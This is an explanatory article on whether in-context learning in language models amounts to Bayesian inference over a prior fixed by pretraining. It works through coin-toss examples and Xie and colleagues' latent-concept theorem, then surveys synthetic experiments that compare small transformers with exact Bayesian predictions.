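# In-Context Learning as Bayesian Inference over a Fixed Pretraining Prior

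## What is in-context learning, and what does it mean to call it Bayesian?

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually continue with the translation. The ability became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. It surprised researchers because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, never explicitly to learn from examples. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that the ability was also not apparent in smaller models and seemed to emerge as models grew.

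One influential explanation of in-context learning is that the model does something equivalent to Bayesian inference. On this account, the model learns many possible tasks during training, each with some initial probability, and the examples in a prompt shift probability towards the tasks that fit them.

### How a language model predicts text

Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. For the opening "so long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and leave very little for "of". To write text, software picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The German noun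 "Trägheit" takes up three tokens in one of the book's examples.

The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion such numbers. Pretraining sets their values. The network predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Meta repeated this over more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. Developers usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions. They then freeze the weights, so every user's prompt passes through the same numbers.

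A prompt changes only the network's activations, the intermediate results it computes on the way to a prediction. These don't persist after a conversation ends, so the model retains nothing it learned from that conversation, as Jurafsky and Martin note.

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text and refines these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at a given position by computing a weighted sum, in which more relevant tokens get larger weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give the example of the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". For the vector at "it", attention draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer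 to either. Attention is also how an example near the start of a prompt can affect the prediction at its end.

### Inferring a task from examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) illustrates in-context learning with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, the last line could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", but the two complete lines make a nationality the likely continuation.

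This is odd text by the standards of pretraining. A biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. It does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues explain the model's success by something that ordinary documents and odd prompts have in common. Behind each document, they suppose, stands a latent concept, an unobserved topic, task or rule that shapes the whole of it. A network that predicts the later sentences of a biography well must have picked up from the earlier ones that the document is a biography. Given a prompt, the same skill can pick up the concept that the examples share. In their notation the prediction is an average over concepts:

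p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the concepts. Xie and colleagues write an integral instead, which also covers a continuous range of concepts. They prove, for a simplified artificial language, that under certain conditions the right concept comes to dominate the average as the number of examples grows.

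### The same reasoning with a coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, and the biased kind lands heads 90% of the time. These two possibilities make up the hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses among which a learner can divide its belief. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any toss, here 0.5 for both. Now the coin lands heads three times. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to this result, which is 0.5³ for the fair coin and 0.9³ for the biased one. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the sum of the two products, 0.427, so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

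| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1464 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.3645 | 0.8536 |

The biased coin now has a posterior of about 0.854. The learner can predict the next toss without deciding which coin it has, by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. The probability of heads is 0.1464 × 0.5 + 0.8536 × 0.9, or about 0.841. This average is the posterior predictive. Before the first toss, the same calculation gave 0.7.

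In the nationality prompt, concepts replace the two coins and the lines of the prompt replace the tosses. The prior reflects how often each concept lay behind the pretraining text. The analogy is imperfect because nobody deliberately chooses a language model's prior and likelihood, as a statistician would. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the balance between prior and evidence comes from training on many tasks and is not set by hand. The network also has no explicit list of hypotheses to which it applies Bayes' rule. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the inference is "amortized", meaning that the work of learning the inference rule is done once, during training, and afterwards a single pass through the network approximates the answer the rule would have given.

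### A hypothesis with a prior of zero

We can add a third hypothesis, that the coin alternates strictly, starting with heads, and give it a prior of 0. If twenty tosses of a new coin follow this pattern exactly, their likelihood is 1 under strict alternation, 0.5²⁰ (a little under one in a million) under the fair coin, and far less under the biased coin. But the rule multiplies the likelihood of 1 by the prior of 0, so strict alternation still gets a probability of 0, as it would after twenty thousand tosses. The fair coin gets nearly all the probability (about 0.99996) only because the biased coin fits even worse, and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5.

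Evidence can raise a tiny prior, but not a prior of zero. If strict alternation starts at one in a million, the same twenty tosses raise it to 0.68, and thirty raise it above 0.999. This is a reason to reserve priors of zero for logical impossibilities. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

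A learner is misspecified when its hypothesis space does not contain the process that produced the data. People in that position sometimes do better than Bayes' rule allows. Someone who had only considered fair and biased coins would probably notice the alternation within a dozen tosses and start to take it seriously as a hypothesis. Philosophers call this change awareness growth. For language models, the question is whether a prompt only moves probability among hypotheses learned in pretraining or can also add a new one. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines skill recognition as selecting a way of generating data that the model saw in pretraining, and skill learning as acquiring a new one from the prompt.

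### Three claims under one name

In machine learning, "Bayesian" can refer to uncertainty about a network's weights, a sense that Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) explicitly set aside in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. For in-context learning, the relevant uncertainty is about the hidden task. Even in this sense, the label covers separate claims about a model's predictions, its internal computation and its hypothesis space, and evidence for one does not necessarily establish the others.

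The claim about predictions is that the model's output probabilities match the posterior predictive. Researchers can check this directly when they have generated the training data themselves. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested it with a variant of the coin example. They trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. They then gave both models the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Under Bayes' rule, the first model's narrower prior should give it an advantage of 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, where each bit doubles the probability assigned to the observed sequence. The measured advantage was 2.293 bits, and the difference is well within the statistical error.

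A claim about internal computation is harder to establish. To predict coin tosses as Bayes' rule requires, a network only needs to count heads and tails and to have learned which forecast goes with each pair of counts. It could turn "three heads, no tails" into 0.841 without computing 0.854, the posterior probability that the coin is biased. The internal claim is that something in the activations does correspond to the posterior. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes this claim precise. In its version, each task has its own vector, and the network's running state contains a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the posterior probability of its task. In the coin example, the vector for "fair" would have a coefficient of 0.146 and the vector for "biased" a coefficient of 0.854. The paper proves that a transformer with such a state needs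 only two more blocks of layers to approximate the Bayesian prediction. The arrangement is therefore sufficient for good predictions, but experiments on a given network's activations are needed to determine whether that network uses it.

Comparing predictions can also mislead because different beliefs can produce the same forecast, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) stress in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* A learner who is certain that the coin lands heads 70% of the time will predict 0.7 for the first toss, exactly like the learner with two hypotheses. After three heads, the learner with two hypotheses predicts 0.841, while the certain learner still predicts 0.7. Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on coins of every bias, gave it a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 heads, and had it generate many long continuations. They treated the share of heads in each completed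 sequence as one sample of the bias implied by the model's predictions. These samples closely followed the correct posterior, and samples from an empty prompt closely followed the correct prior. This method tests implied belief better than a single forecast does, but it uses only generated tokens, so it cannot locate a posterior in the activations.

The remaining claim is that the training tasks fix the hypothesis space, so that no prompt can enlarge it. Good predictions on familiar tasks are weak evidence for this. Suppose a network is trained on twenty-toss sequences from the original fair and biased coins. The perfect alternation would appear about once in two million sequences. The network's average training loss would be almost the same whether it then predicted heads with probability 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires, or with near certainty, because of some general tendency to continue patterns.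 Testing the claim therefore requires data that the training tasks would almost never produce.

Feder and Urbanke ran one such test. They trained a transformer on sequences in which each token stands for a pair of symbols and the two members of the pair evolve independently. At test time they scrambled the 64 token labels, which destroyed the independence. A Bayesian predictor confined to independent pairs can never capture the new pattern, so it keeps predicting worse than a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 tokens, this gap in one condition was 2.299 bits per token for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. The transformer behaved as if its hypothesis space were closed. But 1,024 tokens give only about sixteen observations of what follows each label, which is little data for forming a new hypothesis.

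Work on large language models has mostly assumed the claim. Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining data. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about their work describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model has already acquired. The same post reports an awkward case for this view, in which GPT-3 almost perfectly learned an artificial task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a concept may be composed of simpler parts, such as a familiar operation that permutes labels, so an unseen task can still belong to the family. That may be right, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because with enough freedom to combine parts, almost any task that a model learns would count as one it already had.

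## How could next-word prediction teach a model to infer a hidden task?

The passages in a pretraining corpus aren't labeled with the task behind them, but a model can still learn to infer the task because knowing it makes the next token easier to predict. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) worked out the mathematics of this for meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks. Xie and colleagues later asked whether similar reasoning could explain why few-shot prompts work, even though they look quite unlike the text a language model trains on.

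### What the training loss rewards

Suppose a program picks a task at random, uses it to generate a sequence, and shows the network the sequence but not the task. The network's log loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, given the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token losses add up to the log loss for the whole sequence.

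The loss depends on the sequence alone, so all that matters is how often each sequence turns up across all the tasks:

p(sequence) = Σ p(task) × p(sequence | task)

This distribution is a mixture of the tasks. If the network gives sequences some other probabilities q, then

expected loss of q = expected loss of p + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over sequences that the mixture generates. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p, so the mixture itself is the predictor with the lowest expected log loss.

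The mixture's probability for a next token is its probability for the text so far followed by that token, divided by its probability for the text so far. By Bayes' rule, this equals the average of the tasks' predictions for that token, weighted by each task's posterior probability given the text so far. This average is called the posterior predictive.

In the example of the fair and biased coins, a network can match Bayes' rule without applying it explicitly, just by learning how often heads follows three heads. In a million training sequences, half from each coin, about 427,000 begin with three heads, and about 359,300 of those continue with a fourth. The ratio is 0.841, the same forecast that Bayes' rule gave. Ortega and colleagues call such training data "Bayes-filtered". In these sequences, the average loss on the fourth toss is 0.631 bits with the correct forecast, against 0.708 bits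 with 0.7, the forecast from before the first toss.

Ortega and colleagues also give an upper limit on the extra loss from not knowing the task. The mixture assigns every sequence a probability of at least p(task) × p(sequence | task). Its total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor given the task from the start by at most log₂(1/p(task)) bits, however long the sequence is. This limit is one bit for either coin, about 20 bits for a task with a prior of one in a million, and infinite for a task with a prior of zero.

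All this describes an ideal predictor. A real network approaches it only if its architecture can express the right rule and training finds that rule. Even then, Ortega and colleagues expect a close match only on probable sequences. Like the perfectly alternating tosses, prompt-like text may be so rare in training that errors on it barely change the average loss. If so, a model's behaviour on prompts depends partly on how it generalises from more ordinary text.

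Even a tiny network can get close to the ideal on common sequences. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on runs of ten coin tosses. Its memory states roughly formed a grid of head and tail counts, in which "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" led to almost the same state.

If a model has become such a predictor, a prompt can only condition it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that this limits prompting even for familiar tasks. They pretrained small networks on coins of every bias. A short "soft" prompt, a sequence of optimised vectors that match no actual token, adapted the networks optimally to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. But no prompt adapted them optimally to a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 20% or 80%, because evidence pulls the posterior towards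 one bias and can't leave it evenly split between two distant ones. Further training of the weights could overcome this limit.

### Prompts as improbable documents

Xie and colleagues had to account for prompts being improbable text under the pretraining distribution, a difficulty the derivation does not resolve. Standard theorems about how a posterior concentrates on the truth typically assume that observations are independent and come from the model's own distribution, and prompts violate both assumptions.

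The artificial language consists of hidden Markov models, which generate text from a chain of states that the reader can't see. At each step, the current state emits a token, and the chain then moves to another state with probabilities that depend only on the current one. For biographies, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", which usually follow in that order. The latent concept θ determines the transition probabilities. To generate a document, the program draws a concept from the prior and runs the chain.

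To generate a prompt, the program picks one concept, θ*, and uses it for every example. Each example starts in a freshly drawn state and runs for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input ("Albert Einstein was") and the last is the output ("German"). A delimiter, such as a newline, follows each example. After n examples, the prompt ends with a test input, whose output the model has to predict. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, so the remaining question is what that distribution would predict after text it would rarely generate.

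### How the wrong concepts drop out

The proof compares every concept with θ* through an average log-likelihood ratio per example:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

In the model's prediction, each concept's contribution is multiplied by its prior and by exp(n × r_n(θ)). The second factor is always 1 for θ*, but it shrinks exponentially for any concept whose r_n settles at a negative number. If r_n is −0.5, the factor is 0.0067 after ten examples and 0.000045 after twenty.

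Taking a ratio also helps with the odd jumps. A move from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under other concepts as well as under θ*, so it lowers both the numerator and the denominator. The cancellation is imperfect, and the proof therefore allows for two errors in every example. One, ε_delim, covers differences in how readily the concepts produce delimiters. The other, ε_start, covers the difference between how examples begin in the prompt and how text begins under the pretraining distribution. The evidence against a wrong concept must outweigh both:

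KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

Here KL_j measures how far the wrong concept's prediction for the j-th token of an example diverges, on average, from the correct one. Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if this inequality holds for every other concept. Suppose each token contributes 0.3 and the errors total 2. Six-token examples then give 1.8, which is too little, but seven-token examples give 2.1, which is enough. Adding more six-token examples would not satisfy the condition, because each one adds its own errors. In-context learning might still succeed with six-token examples, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

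Theorem 1 states that if θ* is distinguishable, then as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable output becomes the most probable output under the prompt distribution. The model then makes as few errors as any predictor could. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the model's probabilities for each answer may still be inaccurate.

Every token in an example, including those in the input, is evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. GPT-3 got 69.8% right with five short examples in the prompt and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the short examples did not help (69.6%), but using ten different short examples raised accuracy to 71.4%. The pattern fits the theory, though the gains are small.

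If concepts form a continuous range, some will always lie too close to θ* to meet the condition. These concepts add little error, because their predictions are also close to those of θ*. A concept that fails the condition has a total divergence no larger than the two errors combined, so its average divergence over the k − 1 tokens after the first falls roughly as 1/k. Xie and colleagues prove one version of the result that assumes predictions change smoothly with the concept, and another that varies the length of the test input at random. They describe the excess error rate as also falling roughly as 1/k, but their formula for converting divergence into error behaves like a square root for small values, so for long examples the guaranteed rate is closer to 1/√k.

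### The assumption that the concept is already there

Besides a perfect fit to the pretraining data, the theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The delimiter comes only from special hidden states, which emit nothing else.
2. The probability of reaching a delimiter has fixed bounds under each concept. Ideally, a delimiter is about equally probable under all of them.
3. Examples in the prompt start much as text after a delimiter does in pretraining. Any difference must be too small to change the most probable answer.
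4. The prompt's concept, θ*, belongs to the family of pretraining concepts.
5. Under θ*, every starting state, transition and token has a positive probability, and the prior covers the whole family.

The proof needs the fourth assumption, which the paper states in one line. Wrong concepts lose their share of the prediction only because θ* remains in the sum, with a positive prior and a factor of 1. Without θ*, some wrong concept would dominate the prediction, as the fair coin did when strict alternation had a prior of zero.

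Even when θ* is present, its prior affects how many examples the model needs. With r_n at −0.5, a rival that starts with a million times the prior of θ* keeps a higher posterior probability than θ* for 27 examples. As the prior of θ* approaches zero, this number grows without limit.

Because of the fourth assumption, the theorem can't settle whether pretraining fixes the hypothesis space. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) similarly argues about models of human learning that Bayes' rule relates probabilities over a specified domain but does not explain how a learner came to represent that domain. Some models also learn their priors from experience, but the one in Wu's example still starts with objects and features that already have an interpretation.

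### Testing the theory on synthetic text

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset) to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a lookup table turns the pair into a token. In the biography example, the entity might be Einstein and the property his nationality. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one property to another, while the entity has at least a 90% chance of staying the same at each step. Using 5 equally probable concepts, they generated 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total.

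The researchers trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time. They then tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. The correct answer was always the most probable token, so a perfect score was possible. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length, as the theory predicts. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens, averaged over five training runs, with 95% intervals:

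| Network | Parameters | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues point out that the two larger transformers have the same validation loss but different accuracies. This comparison is weak because the intervals overlap. The LSTM is stronger evidence, since its loss is slightly worse than theirs but its accuracy is 11 percentage points higher than the largest transformer's. Networks that fitted the data perfectly would all give the same answers, but a small difference in average loss evidently allows large differences on prompts, which are rare under the training distribution.

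In-context learning failed in three further experiments with the 4-layer transformer. When the training data contained only one concept, accuracy stayed flat as the prompt grew. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions, even though this data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Varied training data was not enough without a concept in each document that the network could infer. The last experiment used the normal training data but drew the prompts from five new random concepts, which the network did not learn even when given more examples.

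We would expect this failure on unseen concepts from a model that chooses among stored concepts. A prompt of 64 ten-token examples contains 576 transitions within examples, or nearly 60 for each property, and a learner with a broad prior over transition tables could have used them as evidence. But the experiment tested only the least accurate network, and training on five concepts did little to favor a more general method. Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that, in linear regression, the method a model applies in context changes with the number of training tasks.

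GINC also produced some behaviour that a theorem about infinitely many examples can't explain. Reordering the same four examples changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format is at first a distraction. The theorem's assumptions also seem stricter than necessary, since in-context learning worked even though every prompt started from a fixed property, which may break the third assumption.

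### From hidden Markov models to language

Theorem 1 is about a probability distribution and doesn't involve transformers. Nobody has shown that English text meets its assumptions. Nobody can list the concepts behind a web-scale corpus or their priors, so nobody can check whether a given prompt's concept is among them. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the framework also leaves out the effects of model size, architecture and training objective.

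Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, point out that the model of Xie and colleagues also assumes that a document keeps its concept while it moves from one entity to another. In real text, this would mean that biographies of different people tend to appear next to each other in the corpus. Pretraining documents would then already resemble prompts to some extent, which makes the success of in-context learning less surprising.

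Later theorems drop several of the original restrictions. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) replaces hidden Markov models with almost any mixture of tasks, provided that the tasks differ enough and that the text after a newline depends little on the text before it. It also allows for a finite number of examples. The likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one falls exponentially as examples accumulate, even if their labels are random.

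Wies and colleagues also allow the model to be imperfect, within limits. Their proof requires next-token probabilities accurate to within 1 percentage point to keep the in-context error rate within 8 percentage points of the best possible. The probabilities must be this accurate after every possible context, however improbable, which a low average loss does not guarantee. Wies and colleagues still require every task to have a prior probability of at least some fixed positive value, so the number of tasks must be finite. They leave tasks outside the pretraining distribution as an open question.

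Under the earlier limit, not knowing which of N equally probable tasks applies adds at most log N to the total prediction loss, so the average added loss per token is at most log(N) divided by the length of the prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a bound of this form by Jeon and colleagues (2024), for data from a mixture of N transformers. Doubling the number of tasks raises the limit on the total by only one bit, which helps explain how a few examples can be enough to identify one task among many.

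*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) shows how much pretraining a model needs to come close to an ideal Bayesian in regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. The paper splits the expected error into the posterior variance and the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal Bayesian, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The Bayes gap is the difference between the trained model and that ideal.

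For a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention, the upper limit on the Bayes gap has three terms. One depends on the size of the network, one shrinks as the total number of training examples grows, and one shrinks only as the number of training prompts grows. Since each prompt contains a single task, making prompts longer can't fully replace seeing more tasks. If the inputs at test time come from a different distribution, the limit rises in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, but it still applies only to tasks from the pretraining mixture.

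Hahn and Goyal change the family of concepts. In their theory, a grammar builds documents out of reusable operations, such as looking up a capital city or repeating a step for each item in a list. A task is any combination of these operations, so the family has no fixed list of members. Longer combinations have lower priors. The total number of errors over a series of growing prompts is at most proportional to the length of the task's description plus the complexity of expressing repetition in the grammar. This bound partly answers the worry that combinations could explain anything, because it predicts that tasks with longer descriptions will need more examples. Hahn and Goyal observed this in their own transformers and in OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

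Hahn and Goyal also compared kinds of training data. Transformers trained on data modelled closely on GINC could not solve the test tasks, which involved applying and combining ten arbitrary functions. Transformers trained on the output of small random programs did much better, with near-perfect accuracy on the simplest tasks. By design, two of the functions never appeared together in a training program. On most tasks that used both, accuracy was barely lower than with familiar pairs of functions. But when a task required applying one of the two to the result of the other, even the largest transformer failed unless the examples wrote out the intermediate result. So the transformers could not always learn a task from direct examples, even when it only combined functions they had seen in training.

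Training may not reach the predictor that the derivation identifies. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied documents drawn from a limited number of topics. The ideal predictor for such data stores those topics and chooses among them. Another predictor infers each document's topic from its text and is optimal for topics that never appeared in training. Their theory predicts that the second becomes available early, while the first emerges only once the number of training tokens exceeds the number of parameters needed to describe the data source. Transformers trained on this data switched from the second to the first at about the predicted points. With limited data, a model can therefore adapt better to new topics than the ideal predictor for its training distribution.

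## Do small transformers compute the posterior when the prior is known?

Nobody knows the prior behind web text, but researchers choose the prior in a small synthetic experiment. If they can also calculate the exact Bayesian prediction, they can compare a network's output with it, as Feder and Urbanke did with coins.

Small transformers often come very close to the exact Bayesian answer. In most experiments, researchers check only the outputs, but in a few they also search the activations for a posterior.

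### Mixtures of functions

In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) trained transformers on prompts that each list inputs x and their outputs f(x) for a new function f. In the test with the clearest benchmark, x is a list of ten numbers, and f multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The first weight is 3 in half of the prompts and −3 in the rest. The other nine weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

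The training loss was squared error, so the ideal prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. This mean is the average of the estimates for the two families of functions, weighted by each family's posterior probability. The transformer's errors matched those of the ideal prediction almost exactly at every prompt length. The short prompts are the informative ones, because ten noise-free examples determine all of the function's ten weights, and any sensible method then gets the right answer.

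Panwar and colleagues also inferred the weights the network was implicitly using. They collected its predictions for 20 new inputs after the same examples and solved for the weights that would produce those predictions. The weights they recovered were nearly identical to the Bayesian weights. Because the method uses only outputs, the result is evidence that the network's predictions match the Bayesian ones, but it can't show that the network represents the probabilities of the two families.

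Another experiment varied the prior over functions that were sums of waves with up to ten frequencies. When every training function could use all ten, the network's predictions after two examples showed no bias toward any frequency. When low frequencies were more common in the training mixture, its predictions were biased toward them until it had seen enough examples to identify the right frequencies. Making high frequencies more common produced the opposite bias. The network's apparent bias toward simple, low-frequency functions therefore came from its training distribution, as the Bayesian account predicts.

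For some other families, Panwar and colleagues could compare the network only with sampling approximations or strong standard methods, so agreement there is weaker evidence. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a 10-layer transformer approximated the Bayesian prediction less well as the number of dimensions and mixture components grew. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a close match on a harder problem, where the prior is uncertain and the network has to infer which of 2, 5 or 10 priors produced its data.

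### Networks built to imitate Bayes' rule

Bayesian predictions often take too much computation to calculate exactly, so engineers have a practical reason to train a network to produce them. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks for this purpose. A program draws a task from a chosen prior, generates a dataset from that task and hides some of the outputs. A transformer learns to predict the hidden outputs from the rest of the dataset. After training on many such simulated datasets, the transformer can take a real dataset as its prompt and make predictions in one pass, with no further training.

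Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth functions for which the exact predictive distribution has a formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the fit improved with more training datasets. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions uncertain, which leaves no exact formula. The network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times faster. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), later uses include causal inference and prediction from tabular data.

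Müller and colleagues stress that their method models the predictive distribution directly, without forming the posterior over tasks. Its success is therefore evidence only that its predictions match the Bayesian predictions.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues call a task a "Bayesian wind tunnel" if its posterior can be computed exactly and it has far too many possibilities to memorize. In one task, each sequence has its own random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The pairs appear one at a time, and the network predicts each output before seeing it. Bayes' rule gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, therefore falls from log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, at the start to 2 bits when four outputs remain.

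The entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new matchings. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. The KL divergence between them was about 0.0008 nats (0.0012 bits) for new inputs.

A second task uses a new five-state hidden Markov model for every sequence. Each sequence begins with a description of its model, so the network only has to infer the current hidden state. On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, the average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the smooth rise as evidence of a general step-by-step procedure. The errors are still small, but the error at 30 steps is about 170 times the error at 20, so the extreme precision does not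 extend beyond the training length.

A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. So two networks can look nearly Bayesian at familiar lengths even if they have learned different procedures.

The researchers also compared four architectures of roughly similar size, including Mamba, a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input, and an MLP, a plain feedforward network. In a third task, recall, the network had to retrieve the item that was paired with a given cue earlier in the sequence.

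| Network | Matching: entropy error (bits) | Hidden states: entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

The training loss has the same ideal predictor for all four architectures, but not all of them reached it. The LSTM failed on hidden states, although it beat every transformer on the synthetic language of Xie and colleagues. That language had only five fixed concepts, whereas here the network had to apply a new set of probabilities in every sequence.

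Agarwal and colleagues looked inside their networks. In the matching task, the attention outputs fell along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. This is weak evidence for an internal posterior, because the entropy in that task depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a simple count could produce the same curve. The researchers describe their main claim as one about the function from inputs to outputs.

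Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the kind of rule uncertain too. Half of their sequences use a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around after 15. The other half use an arbitrary matching of 16 inputs with 16 outputs. There are 16 rotations, so three pairs that fit one have a probability of 1/16 if the rule is a rotation and 1/(16 × 15 × 14) if it is an arbitrary matching. This ratio of 210 raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.995.

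A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy, and one with 152 million came within 0.005. The researchers then shuffled the symbols in every sequence and put a key at the start. An ideal Bayesian would predict just as well, but the small network's error was 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. A network trained only to read the key was perfectly accurate, while one trained to read the key and then add reached 18.6% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

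Shuffling the symbols did not cause this problem when the special rule was that f swaps inputs in pairs, so that applying f twice returns the original input. A network can check this rule by matching symbols, without arithmetic, and the transformer's error was 0.009 bits. So even with a known prior and unlimited training sequences, whether a transformer learns the Bayesian prediction depends on the computation the prediction requires.

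### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, searched for a belief state, their term for a posterior over the hidden states of a process. One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Under both beliefs, the next digit is 0 with probability 1/2, but the digit after that is 0 with probability 1 under the first belief and 1/4 under the second.

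Two different beliefs can give the same next-token forecast. A transformer could discard the difference between them and work it out again later, because it can always look back at earlier tokens. Finding the difference in its activations would be evidence that it represents more than a next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely tracked distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but tracked distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The map needed activations from all the layers together.

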